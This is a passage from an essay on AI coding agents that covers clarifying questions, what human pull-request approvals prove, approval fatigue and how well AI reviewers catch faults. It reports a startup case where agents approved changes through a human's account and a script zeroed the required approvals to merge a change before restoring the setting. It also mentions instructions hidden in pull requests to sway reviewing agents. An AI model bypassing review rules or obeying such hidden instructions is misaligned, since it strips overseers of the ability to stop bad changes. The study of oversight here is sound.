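This order differs from what Kim and colleagues found in RealSWE, where the desired behaviour was the most useful detail for fixing bugs and the steps for reproducing a fault added little. The difference may be due to the agents. *Asking What Matters* used a mid-sized open model limited to 30 turns. Such an agent has more need of an error message that points to the faulty file than a stronger one, which can run the program and produce the error itself. Training a stronger agent with a reward based on a weaker agent's needs may therefore give it the wrong priorities.

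To study what users can answer, the team had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano write questions about 500 vague reports. They counted a question as answerable if the answer was missing from the vague report but present in the full one. Answerable questions tended to request something the user could copy or observe, such as "Share the stack trace" (the list of steps a program was carrying out when it failed). The others typically concerned the program's internals, such as "What is the middleware execution order?" When the models asked more questions, the results didn't reliably improve, and users could answer a smaller share of the questions.

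The researchers then trained a small model, which they call CLARITI, with this reward for each set of questions:

reward = ¼ × (new + varied + answerable + relevant)

"New" is the share of questions whose answers aren't already in the request, "varied" is the share that aren't near-copies of other questions, and "answerable" is the share that the full report answers. "Relevant" is an average weight for the kinds of detail requested, with error information weighted most heavily. The scoring follows that order, and a set of questions that does badly at one step gets nothing for the later steps. Without the first step, the model could collect points by asking for facts the user had just given, because those questions are the easiest to answer.

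The team tested the questions on 250 tasks. A separate coding agent did the work after a simulated user had replied:

| Source of the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
| CLARITI without the "answerable" reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
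| CLARITI without the "relevant" reward | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Full request | 41.6% | – | – |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three tasks, so they were about equally useful. Its main advantage was needing 41% fewer questions. It used 26% of its questions to ask for error information, compared with 10% for GPT-5. On one task where GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer, CLARITI asked none.

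Even so, by the team's own measure, users could answer fewer than four in ten of its questions. A person would get about two questions per task that they couldn't answer, compared with about three from GPT-5.

The researchers' table doesn't support their further claim that unanswerable questions harm the work by cluttering what the coding agent reads. CLARITI trained without the reward for answerable questions still did slightly better than asking no questions, and GPT-5 Nano solved more tasks than that version with an equally low share of answerable questions. Something else must have gone wrong in that version's training.

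The experiment doesn't test the decision at the centre of the refund example. CLARITI only had to write questions, and it had one chance to do so before the coding began. An agent that has to interrupt its own work must first notice that information is missing. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* proposes a reward closer to that problem, for agents that search databases, change orders and make bookings. It rewards only questions that narrow down what the user might want.

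### Plan modes and questions that don't stop the work

Commercial products mostly offer simpler remedies, such as Codex's plan mode, and their makers publish little testing of them. OpenAI also suggests that users with only a rough idea of what they want tell Codex to interview them and challenge their assumptions until the request is concrete. It does not report how many wrong guesses either method prevents.

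SWE-Clar provides some indirect support for asking questions before coding, because its agents did worse when they asked during coding instead. But the pair of agents in *Ask or Assume?* did well while asking 43% of its questions in the middle of the work. The type of job probably matters, since SWE-Clar's agents built programs from scratch, whereas repairing an existing program raises questions that nobody could have anticipated. A plan mode should therefore help more with new software than with repairs, and it can't replace the ability to ask later.

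More conversation doesn't guarantee a good result either. In SWE-Interact, a benchmark from Scale Labs, a simulated user starts with a vague request, gradually reveals requirements, reviews the work and adds new constraints. The best models solved about half of the tasks when they received each one in a single message, and a quarter when they worked with this user. Agents that ask for more information also need to be able to revise what they have already built.

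Teams can write their own rules about questions in AGENTS.md. The article on Codex gives a sample that includes an instruction never to guess and a warning that guessing fails 91% of the time on ambiguous tasks. That figure comes from ClarEval, where success was 8.9% on programming exercises that researchers had deliberately made ambiguous. It is far too high for work in a real repository, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 54.8% of the vague tasks in *Ask or Assume?* without asking anything. An agent that followed the sample might ask about every small choice, and the article reports no test of it.

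For unattended work, the most promising of these products is the asynchronous question tool, which sends a question without waiting for the reply. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 can use one to request clarification and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Calculations by Wang and colleagues suggest this should save time when an agent has plenty of other work, but OpenAI's guidance gives no results from using the tool. Much depends on whether the agent can tell which work doesn't depend on the answer. The shop's agent could safely build the cancel button while the manager was asleep, but if it also wrote the confirmation email, it would have to remember in the morning that the email promised a full refund.

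## What a human approval shows

Suppose the shop's agent built the cancel button around the refund rule it guessed, and a reviewer approves the pull request. GitHub records who approved it, when, and for which version of the code. The record looks the same whether the reviewer spent an hour testing refunds or never opened the files.

A recorded approval is effective if the reviewer would probably have refused had the change been bad. A reviewer can give effective approvals for months without objecting to anything, as long as the changes are good. But the record doesn't show whether an approval was effective, because that depends on what the reviewer would have done with a worse change. Researchers can test this by planting a fault and seeing who notices. Otherwise they can only ask whether the reviewer was in a position to stop a bad change.

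### What an effective approval needs

A reviewer needs enough time to examine the change, and enough understanding of the code and its purpose to recognise a mistake. For example, someone who can follow every line of a shop's refund code may still miss a mistake if they don't know the refund policy.

The reviewer also needs some independence from the author, or they will repeat the author's mistakes. If the agent's code gives customers a full refund until delivery, and its summary wrongly describes that as the policy, a reviewer who checks the code only against the summary will approve it. Finally, the reviewer needs the power to refuse the change. If a colleague can merge it anyway, or has already merged it, the reviewer can only complain, however much expertise and time they have.

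An approval is harder to judge when it comes from the developer whose own agent wrote the code. This resembles a programmer approving her own work, but the developer didn't write the code, so she can read it with fresh eyes and throw it away if she doesn't like it. She also knows best what she asked for. But if she didn't think about refunds, for example, when she wrote the request, she may not think about them when she reads the result. And unlike a programmer who wrote the code herself, she may not know why a particular line is there.

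She can therefore catch coding mistakes and misread instructions before she approves the code, but she is much less likely to catch gaps in her own thinking. A colleague is more likely to ask about refunds, but less likely to notice that the agent built something she never wanted.

### Approvals that an agent submitted

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a case in which nobody can say whether a person made the decision. Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup whose software reads confidential financial documents for credit funds. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how a company protects client data, and wanted to show that a second person had approved every change.

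From 3 October 2026, GitHub blocked any change to the company's main code unless another account had approved it and the required tests had passed. Over the next two weeks, the team merged 263 changes, excluding routine bot updates, and all met both conditions. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted from Manji's account. Of those 71 changes, 57 also carried markers showing that an agent had worked on them.

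As the team had intended, an agent reviewed a colleague's pull request, confirmed that the tests had passed, and approved it through Manji's account. Manji made some of the decisions himself and left others to the agent, but he kept no record of which. Nobody can now establish who decided each of the 71 approvals, and some may well have been careful human decisions.

The other 192 approvals came from the company's two engineers, but agents took part in some of those too. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked what the agents had found and decided whether to post the review, usually after reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line". This is a real human check, though Manji points out that a person who validates an agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed.

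The same engineer said that approving a pull request again took almost no effort when an update had left the proposed change untouched. That is reasonable, because the earlier reading still applies, but it means that a count of approvals overstates how much reviewing took place.

On 16 October, the engineer approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", which was to fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded two ordinary ones. Both pull requests were then merged through Manji's account, although nobody had met the condition. The engineer later proposed a separate fix for one of them.

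In this case the reviewer understood the change well enough to find the problem, but the approval did not block it. Manji concludes that reviewers who have a condition should request changes, which blocks the merge, instead of writing the condition into an approval.

Before 3 October, the team's agents could also bypass the rule. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. From 28 September to 2 October, 18 of 59 merges had no valid prior approval, most of them during a recorded security emergency. Reviewers never approved four of the 18. They approved the other 14 only after the merge, when a review could lead somebody to undo a bad change but couldn't prevent it from being merged.

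Both engineers said review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code they were reviewing, such as real data or extreme values. One ran a new test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automatic checks had passed. Both thought that reading the changed lines alone added little.

Manji recommends giving agents their own GitHub identities and requiring approval from a list that contains only people. GitHub has a similar rule for its own coding agent, under which the approval of the person who requested the work doesn't count towards the required reviews. These measures would show whether a person approved a change, but not how carefully they reviewed it. Manji's case is strong evidence that a team can have a perfect approval record without showing who made the decisions. It gives little indication of how common the problem is, because it comes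 from a team of three and Manji both managed the engineers and wrote the paper.

### How often people review agents' changes

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written for popular projects, using AIDev, a public dataset of GitHub pull requests. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review and 22.7% had reviews only from AI systems. People visibly took part in the remaining 15.9%.

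People took part in reviewing agents' code about as rarely as they did human-written code. The team compared 9,616 agent pull requests with 5,574 human ones from the same projects and found that people helped review 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the human ones.

Of 6,354 human comments on the agents' pull requests, 25.9% steered an agent, for example by naming it and telling it to fix something, compared with only 1.6% of 4,412 comments on human pull requests. Duma and colleagues suggest that human involvement has partly shifted from evaluating code to directing agents.

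The definitions produce some of this difference. A reviewer's request to repair a failing test counts as ordinary review if she makes it to a colleague but as steering if she makes it to an agent, though she may have read the code just as closely in both cases. Steering and ordinary review together make up 91.5% of human comments on agents' changes and 95.2% on human changes, which is a small gap. Ordinary review isn't all evaluation, since it includes comments such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) reports that reviewers write more warmly about agents' code, but a friendly tone isn't evidence of close reading.

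Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, mainly build a theory of how agents affect review from blog posts and Reddit discussions. They began, however, with a count of their own, covering 2,860 public projects that had received pull requests from both agents and people. For each project, they worked out who had taken part in reviewing the changes that were eventually merged, and then averaged the results across projects:

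| People who took part in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The comparison in the second row depends on whether the agent counts as the author. If it does, the person who ran it counts as a separate reviewer, and 65.5% of agent pull requests had an independent human reviewer, compared with 48.0% of human ones. If the agent is only a tool, that person is reviewing their own work, and the share for agent pull requests drops to 25.4%, about half the human share.

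Which answer is right depends on the kind of fault. The person who ran the agent can catch its coding mistakes, so it makes sense to count her for those. For a fault like the refund rule, which she may have overlooked herself, the 25.4% figure is the better guide.

### Why the published shares differ

Depending on how researchers count, the share of agents' changes that went unreviewed ranges from about 12% to 84%:

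| Pull requests counted | Meaning of "unreviewed" | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDev, popular projects | No recorded review by a person or an AI | 61.4% | – |
| AIDev, popular projects | No person took part | 84.1% | – |
| AIDev, projects with both kinds | No recorded review by a person or an AI | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AIDev, projects with both kinds | No person took part | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| 2,860 projects, merged changes, average of the projects' shares | No person took part | 34.5% | 30.5% |
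| 2,860 projects, merged changes, all pooled, February 2026 | No person took part | about 12% | about 14% |

The share of AIDev's agent pull requests with no review of any kind depends heavily on which projects are counted. It falls from 61.4% to 28.9% when the count covers only projects that also have human pull requests in the collection. An unreviewed change can do harm only if somebody merges it, and the AIDev figures include proposals that nobody merged. A maintainer (a person who looks after a public project) may ignore a proposal she doesn't want.

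The share of unreviewed pull requests also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose a large project merges 1,000 agent pull requests, 100 of them unreviewed, and a small one merges 10, all unreviewed. Averaging the two projects' shares gives (10% + 100%) ÷ 2 = 55%, which describes a typical project. Pooling the pull requests gives 110 ÷ 1,010, or about 11%, which describes a typical pull request.

When Agarwal and colleagues pooled all the changes, the unreviewed share of agents' merged work fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the human rate. An average over the whole period would not show this drop. They contrast the trend with a study by Yu and colleagues, which found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they saw more agent code. Both findings could be true, because projects can send more changes to reviewers while each reviewer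 looks less closely.

All of these figures are based on recorded activity. A maintainer who studies every line and then merges without commenting looks the same in the data as one who never opened the files. A developer may also have watched her agent work and read the result before opening the pull request. On the other hand, a one-word comment counts as a review. The shares could therefore understate or overstate how many changes were effectively checked.

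The time a change waits before merging is no better as a measure of review. Early in 2026, the median agent pull request took two to three hours from opening to merging, compared with about eight hours for human pull requests. Most of that time may be waiting, and the total doesn't show how long anyone spent reading the change.

### What reviewers say they want to see

If the records can't show how carefully people review, the reviewers themselves might say. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 software practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI:

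| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the start | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what most often settles approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Their own reasoning through the critical cases is what most often settles it | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change if one part remained unverified | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve such a change and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
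| Would pause the review if it was unclear who owned the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents were more likely to run or inspect the tests when AI had written the code (65.0%, against 52.1% for human code), but less willing to accept passing tests as enough. These findings are consistent because tests based on the agent's wrong refund rule can catch a coding slip but not the mistake in the rule.

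Respondents reported using about three methods on average to verify difficult logic, whether or not AI wrote the code. For AI-written code, they relied less on the author's explanation and more on running the code or rewriting part of it. Of the 158 people who explained why approving AI-written changes was harder, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, such as business rules that nobody had written down.

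These answers are self-reported. The question about human code always came first, on the same page, which may have encouraged respondents to give a stricter answer about AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) has a similar result and the same weakness. Even when the automatic checks had passed, its respondents were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation. The gap was widest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), where 146 people rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher.

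It isn't clear that projects behave this way in practice. Among the projects in Agarwal and colleagues' count that merged some changes unreviewed, 41% of agents' refactoring changes were merged without human review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. The survey respondents may work on other projects, or they may have read the changes without recording a review. Even so, a reviewer's stated standards are poor evidence that a particular approval met them.

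### What a 93% approval rate means

A permission prompt involves a much smaller decision than a pull request does. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these prompts. Anthropic connects this with "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The figure is compatible with fatigue, but also with perfect attention. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and 70 of the actions are harmful. A user who refuses exactly those 70 has an approval rate of 93%. She would have the same rate if only 10 actions were harmful and she approved all of them, but refused 70 harmless ones because she would have done the job differently.

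In symbols, let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *a* the share of harmless requests that the user approves, and *b* the share of harmful ones she approves:

approval rate = (1 − *h*) × *a* + *h* × *b*

Only *b* measures whether the approvals are effective, and it hardly affects the overall approval rate. If 1% of requests are harmful, catching all of them instead of none lowers that rate by only one percentage point. A high rate may mean that the agent rarely asks for anything dangerous, that people have stopped reading the requests, or both.

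In August 2026, Anthropic put the approval rate at 97% and reported that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Users therefore don't agree to everything they are shown. But a plan contains far more to disagree with than a command to list some files, so the difference between the two rates doesn't prove that people approve commands out of habit.

Measuring *b* requires planting a harmful request. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, so *b* was about 86%. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, which suggests the danger wasn't especially well hidden.

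Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue from the session can't explain why testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands near the start. Some may have arrived with the habit of approving commands, and others may not have understood the command or may have seen no reason to care.

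Anthropic published the study to support its decision to replace most prompts with the automated check. The testers also had no files of their own at risk and were presumably keen to finish the tasks. People protecting their own work may do better, but even if they caught twice as many dangerous commands, they would still approve nearly three in four. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against relying on prompts than the 93% is.

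### How well people find faults in code

A faulty pull request may be hundreds of lines long, unlike a dangerous command, which fits on one line. Singh and colleagues, in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), had 385 participants review a set of changes and decide whether to accept a suggested revision. Some participants saw simple code and others saw complex code. The suggestion was labelled as coming from a person or an AI, and was either correct or incorrect.

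Participants accepted incorrect suggestions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, either alone or in combination with complexity. These results support the view that a reviewer's understanding of the code limits what they can catch, whoever wrote it. They also give some reason to doubt that the stricter standards people report for AI-written code change their decisions, although a single suggestion is a much narrower case than the ones the survey asked about.

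Other experiments on labels have had mixed results. Rahman and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Huang, Leach and colleagues in which 37 students were slightly less likely to accept changes labelled as a machine's work. In a 2024 study of 28 students by Tang, Chen and colleagues, those who knew a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better. A label may therefore prompt people to check more carefully in some tasks. These experiments tested the effect of knowing or believing who wrote the code, so they don't establish whether an agent's faults are harder to find than a person's.

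People may also judge code by qualities that are easier to see than correctness. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), readability was the most prominent reason participants gave for both accepting and rejecting changes. The shop's incorrect refund rule could still be easy to read. A few participants said they deferred to the AI, including one who wrote of following its "argumentation and recommendation". Such reasons made up only 3.4% of responses, but people don't always notice or admit what influenced them.

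Help from an AI makes it harder to judge a reviewer's independence. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automatically generated review. They thought most of the issues the model raised were valid. As with the 93% of permission prompts, this alone doesn't show whether the developers judged the issues for themselves or deferred to the model, because the model may have been right most of the time.

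A team can estimate how effective its own approvals are by borrowing the method of the planted command. It could add known faults, including some wrong business rules, to practice pull requests that can't reach customers, and count how many its reviewers find. A small trial gives only a rough estimate, but a more informative one than a year of recorded approvals. If reviewers catch 15 of 20 faults, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%.

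## Whether AI reviewers can replace human reviewers

If human approvals often fail to stop bad changes, a team could try to improve them or stop requiring them. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that for most changes, an agent's approval should replace a person's. Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, draws on earlier research and offers no new experiment.

### The case for ending mandatory review

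Monperrus's first premise is that human review is slow and misses a lot. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on it, and a change often waits more than a day for useful feedback. Most review comments are style points, small improvements or questions about intent, and a 2015 study at Microsoft concluded that reviews rarely catch deep errors in logic. He thinks agents make this worse because their code looks right, passes its tests and takes too long to scrutinise properly, so people approve it.

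The second premise is that agents can check more than human reviewers can, and faster. A reviewing agent can read the whole file, its history, the tests and the documentation. It can also run the program, fix a fault and rerun the tests, at any hour and without tiring.

He concludes from these that people should spend their time writing precise specifications and handling exceptions. He would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. Ordinary features, bug fixes and refactoring would need only an agent's approval.

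This argument holds even if AI reviewers aren't excellent, as long as the few extra faults a person would find in a routine change, after an agent has checked it, are worth less than the person's time.

Both premises and the conclusion have weak points. Some of the evidence that people miss faults comes from researchers who valued review for other reasons, such as spreading knowledge through a team. Monperrus replies that agents can write explanations on demand, but concedes that teams would lose informal conversation and need mentoring to make up for it.

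Monperrus's main evidence for the second premise is that agents now solve most tasks on SWE-bench. That benchmark tests whether agents can write a repair, which is a different task from finding the fault in someone else's plausible repair. An agent may also approve a bad change without any sign of doubt. Monperrus proposes having several independent agents review each change, requiring them all to agree, and training them to report uncertainty. He acknowledges that he has no full answer to attackers who hide instructions to the reviewing agent inside a pull request.

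The conclusion relies on people writing down what they want, which the developers in *RealSWE* seldom did.

### Faster decisions in 1.02 million pull requests

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, followed 207 public projects through three periods. In the first, only people and simpler tools reviewed changes. In the second, language models began commenting on changes. In the third, agents that could also explore the project and run tools began reviewing too. The team measured speed as days from opening a pull request to the final decision, per 1,000 changed lines.

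For quality, they counted six "review smells", which are warning signs in the review process:

- the decision took more than two days
- one reviewer handled at least half of the author's pull requests
- the change exceeded 500 lines
- reviewers asked for changes more than three times
- the description was empty or gave no context
- nobody except the author took part

The table compares the period before AI reviewers with the agent period. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

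| How projects adopted AI reviewers | Share of projects | Days per 1,000 lines, before | Change | Pull requests with a smell, before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 | −2.5* | 83.8% | +2.0 points |
| Early, with language models | 22% | 5.4 | −0.1 | 83.6% | +4.4 points* |
| Late, with agents | 32% | 10.4 | −4.5* | 81.0% | +2.5 points |

Reviews that an agent started, or that involved several agents, were faster than human-only reviews in the first and third groups. Typically, an agent posted a summary and a person replied with one short comment. In one such review, the person had checked very little and wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change.

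Dividing time by lines also makes reviews of large changes look fast. Two days spent on a 500-line change counts as four days per 1,000 lines, while two days spent on a 1,000-line change counts as two. In the same two groups, reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes, so some of their apparent speed may come from the formula.

A bigger problem with the quality measure is that even an excellent AI reviewer would raise the smell count. Reviews involving AI had more smells than human-only reviews, mainly because of one smell, a single reviewer handling more than half of an author's changes. It rose from 16% of human-only reviews to 53% of those with agents. A tool that a project installs to review everything will produce this smell by design. Zhong and colleagues interpret the increase as a narrowing of perspectives, which is possible. The study didn't count the faults that got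 through, so it can't show whether AI reviewers catch more or fewer than people do.

### How many faults AI reviewers find

The best recent test of that is *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), in which three Claude models reviewed 90 agent-written repairs to Django, a widely used tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests. Stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong and 35 correct. The models could read and run the code and write their own tests, but couldn't see the official repair. Each model reviewed every repair at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering.

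| Reviewer | Wrong repairs accepted, low effort | Wrong repairs accepted, high effort | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 8.6 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 3.2 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 0.5 cents |

False alarms were much rarer. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected a correct repair in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%.

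By the team's count, about 17 in every 100 Django repairs that pass the ordinary tests fail the stricter ones. At high effort, Opus would accept about 8 of those 17. If it also rejected 9% of the 83 good repairs, it would accept 76 of them, and 8 of the 84 accepted repairs (about 9%) would be wrong. The review costs roughly ten cents a change and nearly halves the share of bad repairs, so it is very useful as an extra check but would do poorly as the only one. Shen and colleagues also conclude that no setting is a strong gate, although two of them work for a company whose product uses AI review as a gate.

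They didn't give the same repairs to people, who might have done worse. Two other benchmarks seem to offer a comparison with people, but their designs are biased in opposite directions. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced each of 174 known bugs to the pull request that had introduced it. The best AI reviewers, using models about a year old, found a third of the bugs. The projects had merged all 174 changes, so whatever review they had at the time missed every one of these bugs.

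Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, started instead from problems that human reviewers had raised on 350 pull requests. Eight models found 15–31% of these problems when shown little more than the changed lines, and did worse when given more context. The human reviewers score 100% by construction, because problems they overlooked don't count. Neither benchmark can show whether people or AI systems review better, but together they suggest that the two notice different things, which favours using both.

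Catching more faults usually means raising more false alarms. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers on 47 planted defects and 69 sound changes. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 46 of the defects but rejected 40 of the sound changes, each time because it judged the tests inadequate. *OpenCodeReview* (2026), which promotes its own review tool, reports a similar trade-off for Claude Code. With two of the models tested, Claude Code found 23–29% of known problems, but only 7–8% of its comments matched one. With Claude Opus 4.8, it found 13% of the problems, and 16% of its comments matched a known problem.

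False alarms also limit Monperrus's proposal that several agents must agree. If two reviewers each independently reject 9% of good changes, and either can block a merge, together they block 1 − 0.91² ≈ 17% of good changes. Somebody then has to check those changes, or an agent has to rework code that was already right.

*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) studied AI reviewers in everyday use and counted a tool's suggestion as useful if the developer then acted on it. Developers acted on 75.5% of suggestions from the most precise commercial tool. The tool with the widest coverage had raised about half of the issues that developers went on to fix. That second figure overstates the tools' coverage because it leaves out faults that neither the tool nor the developer noticed. Scores were almost 28 points lower for changes of 1,000 or more lines than for changes of up to 50 lines,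 mostly because the tools found fewer of the problems. Two of the study's authors work for companies whose tools it ranks.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that developers took up far fewer AI suggestions in older data. Projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those from people. The two studies' figures for AI suggestions are not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues' higher figure covers only pull requests where somebody visibly responded after the AI review. More than half of all the merged changes they examined showed no human activity after the AI review.

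### When two reviewers miss the same faults

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first:

share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their errors are independent, the second misses 20% of the faults the first missed, so 4% (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If the second misses every fault the first missed, 20% get past both, and the second review adds nothing.

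In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. A fresh session of Claude missed 94 of the errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed 86. Both models missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent, so their blind spots partly overlapped.

Two separate reviews by Claude did worse, missing 86 errors between them. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The study is also small, and it used an automatic matching program to determine which errors each reviewer had found. However, three runs of the same Claude review found 56, 37 and 29 errors, which casts doubt on Monperrus's description of agent reviews as "deterministic".

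A model that misses 20% of the faults in other people's code may miss far more in its own, because the faults that remain are ones it failed to recognise while writing. If it relied on a false rule when it wrote the code, it will probably apply the same rule when it reviews. Using a stronger model may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models, and also among models from the same developer.

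Still, a model may sometimes review its own work as well as another model does. On the ten code modules in Song's test, a fresh session of Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on a measure that combines faults found with false alarms, though the difference could be due to chance.

AI reviews often come from the same product that wrote the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 agent-written pull requests with an AI review. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of them, although one product can run different models and a person may also have reviewed the change.

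Several AI review tools together flag more potential problems than one does. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) describes an engineer who ran four tools on 146 pull requests. The tools commented on 617 places in the code, and 93.4% of those places drew a comment from only one tool. This supports Osmani's case for combining different tools, but it also suggests that each tool is far from complete. If each had independently found half of the problems present, only about 27% of the problems found would have been flagged by just one tool. Either every tool missed most of the problems, or many of the comments weren't about real problems.

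### Rules that nobody wrote down

Using a different model to review the code can't make up for a missing requirement. If the shop's coding agent writes a rule that gives a full refund until delivery, and neither the request nor the repository contains a different rule, the reviewing agent has nothing to compare it with.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) tested AI reviewers on bugs that break field-specific rules. Four AI reviewers each examined five short functions five times, without being told the rules. One function broke a published rule about medical diagnosis codes, and all 20 reviews missed it. Another swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the swap every time, while all five of Claude's reviews described the swapped figures as correct.

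Zietsman realised that the reviewer in an earlier trial had been checking the code against rules accidentally stated in the descriptions inside it. These tests are small, and their bugs were chosen to illustrate a point. The rules were public, though, whereas a shop's refund policy may be known only to its manager and so be absent from any training data.

An AI reviewer could still notice that customers can cancel while a parcel is on its way, and ask whether the shop wants that. The first agent should have asked this clarifying question earlier, when there was less code to change. A human reviewer might miss the problem as well, but a colleague who has handled refund complaints has knowledge that isn't in the repository.

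Unwritten requirements also complicate the Django results, because in 32 of the 55 wrong repairs the stricter test checked behaviour that the written request may not have required. A reviewer who accepted one of those repairs may have judged it correctly against the request, even though it differed from what the project's developers wanted. Without those 32 repairs, the experiment no longer shows that more effort catches more faults.

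Monperrus exempts changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen, so the refund rule doesn't refute him, but the exemption is hard to apply. If it covers every request that leaves out something important, a large share of ordinary features still need human review. If it covers only the gaps that somebody has noticed, the cancel button skips human review as a routine feature, because nobody knew that a rule was missing.

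### Automation, sorting by risk, and reviewing plans

Full automation is easiest to defend where mistakes would do little harm. Osmani considers it reasonable for a person working alone on software without users, provided the tests are real. The shop has customers and takes payments. With full automation, it would rely on a reviewer that may accept nearly half of the plausible mistakes, and on requirements it hasn't written down.

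Sorting changes by risk concentrates human review where errors would do the most harm. In Osmani's version, a change to a minor setting gets automatic checks and a glance. A change to payments gets tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and review by the person responsible for that part of the system. Suppose a team has 20 hours a week to review 200 changes. If it divides the time equally, each change gets 6 minutes. If it spends 30 minutes on each of 30 risky changes, it has 5 hours left for the other 170, or under 2 minutes each.

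The gain depends on picking the right 30. The refund rule is only a line or two long, so sorting by size could miss it. Sorting by what the code affects would catch it, because the rule moves money. Osmani has agents sort incoming pull requests first, then briefly confirms the ones they consider safe. That is sensible, but a change that an agent wrongly calls safe gets the least human attention. A team can check for such mistakes by fully reviewing a few randomly chosen changes that the agents called safe.

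Projects may already be roughly sorting changes by whether they need human review. Among projects that merge some changes unreviewed, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged without human review, compared with 25% of agents' bug fixes. For human-written changes, the unreviewed share varied only between 8% and 14%.

In the third arrangement, people work on the plan and the tests and leave the code to machines. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading code. He writes detailed plans, runs 20 to 30 agents against them, and has an automatic gate check the results. He also works alone, so nobody else needs to understand the code yet.

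A large advantage of this arrangement for the shop is that it can expose the missing rule before any code exists. Zietsman recommends writing requirements as examples that a computer can run, in the form "given this situation, when this happens, then this must follow". The manager might begin, "Given an order that left the warehouse this morning, when the customer cancels, then", and she would have to choose a refund rule to finish the sentence. From then on, a test can enforce her choice whichever model writes or reviews the code.

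Such examples caught every bug in Zietsman's trials, but he wrote them knowing where the bugs were. A manager who never thinks of parcels in transit won't write an example that covers them, and an agent that drafts the tests for her may build its own guess into them. She would need to read those tests closely, but the figures from Agarwal and colleagues suggest that tests are among the agent-written changes people are most willing to merge unread.

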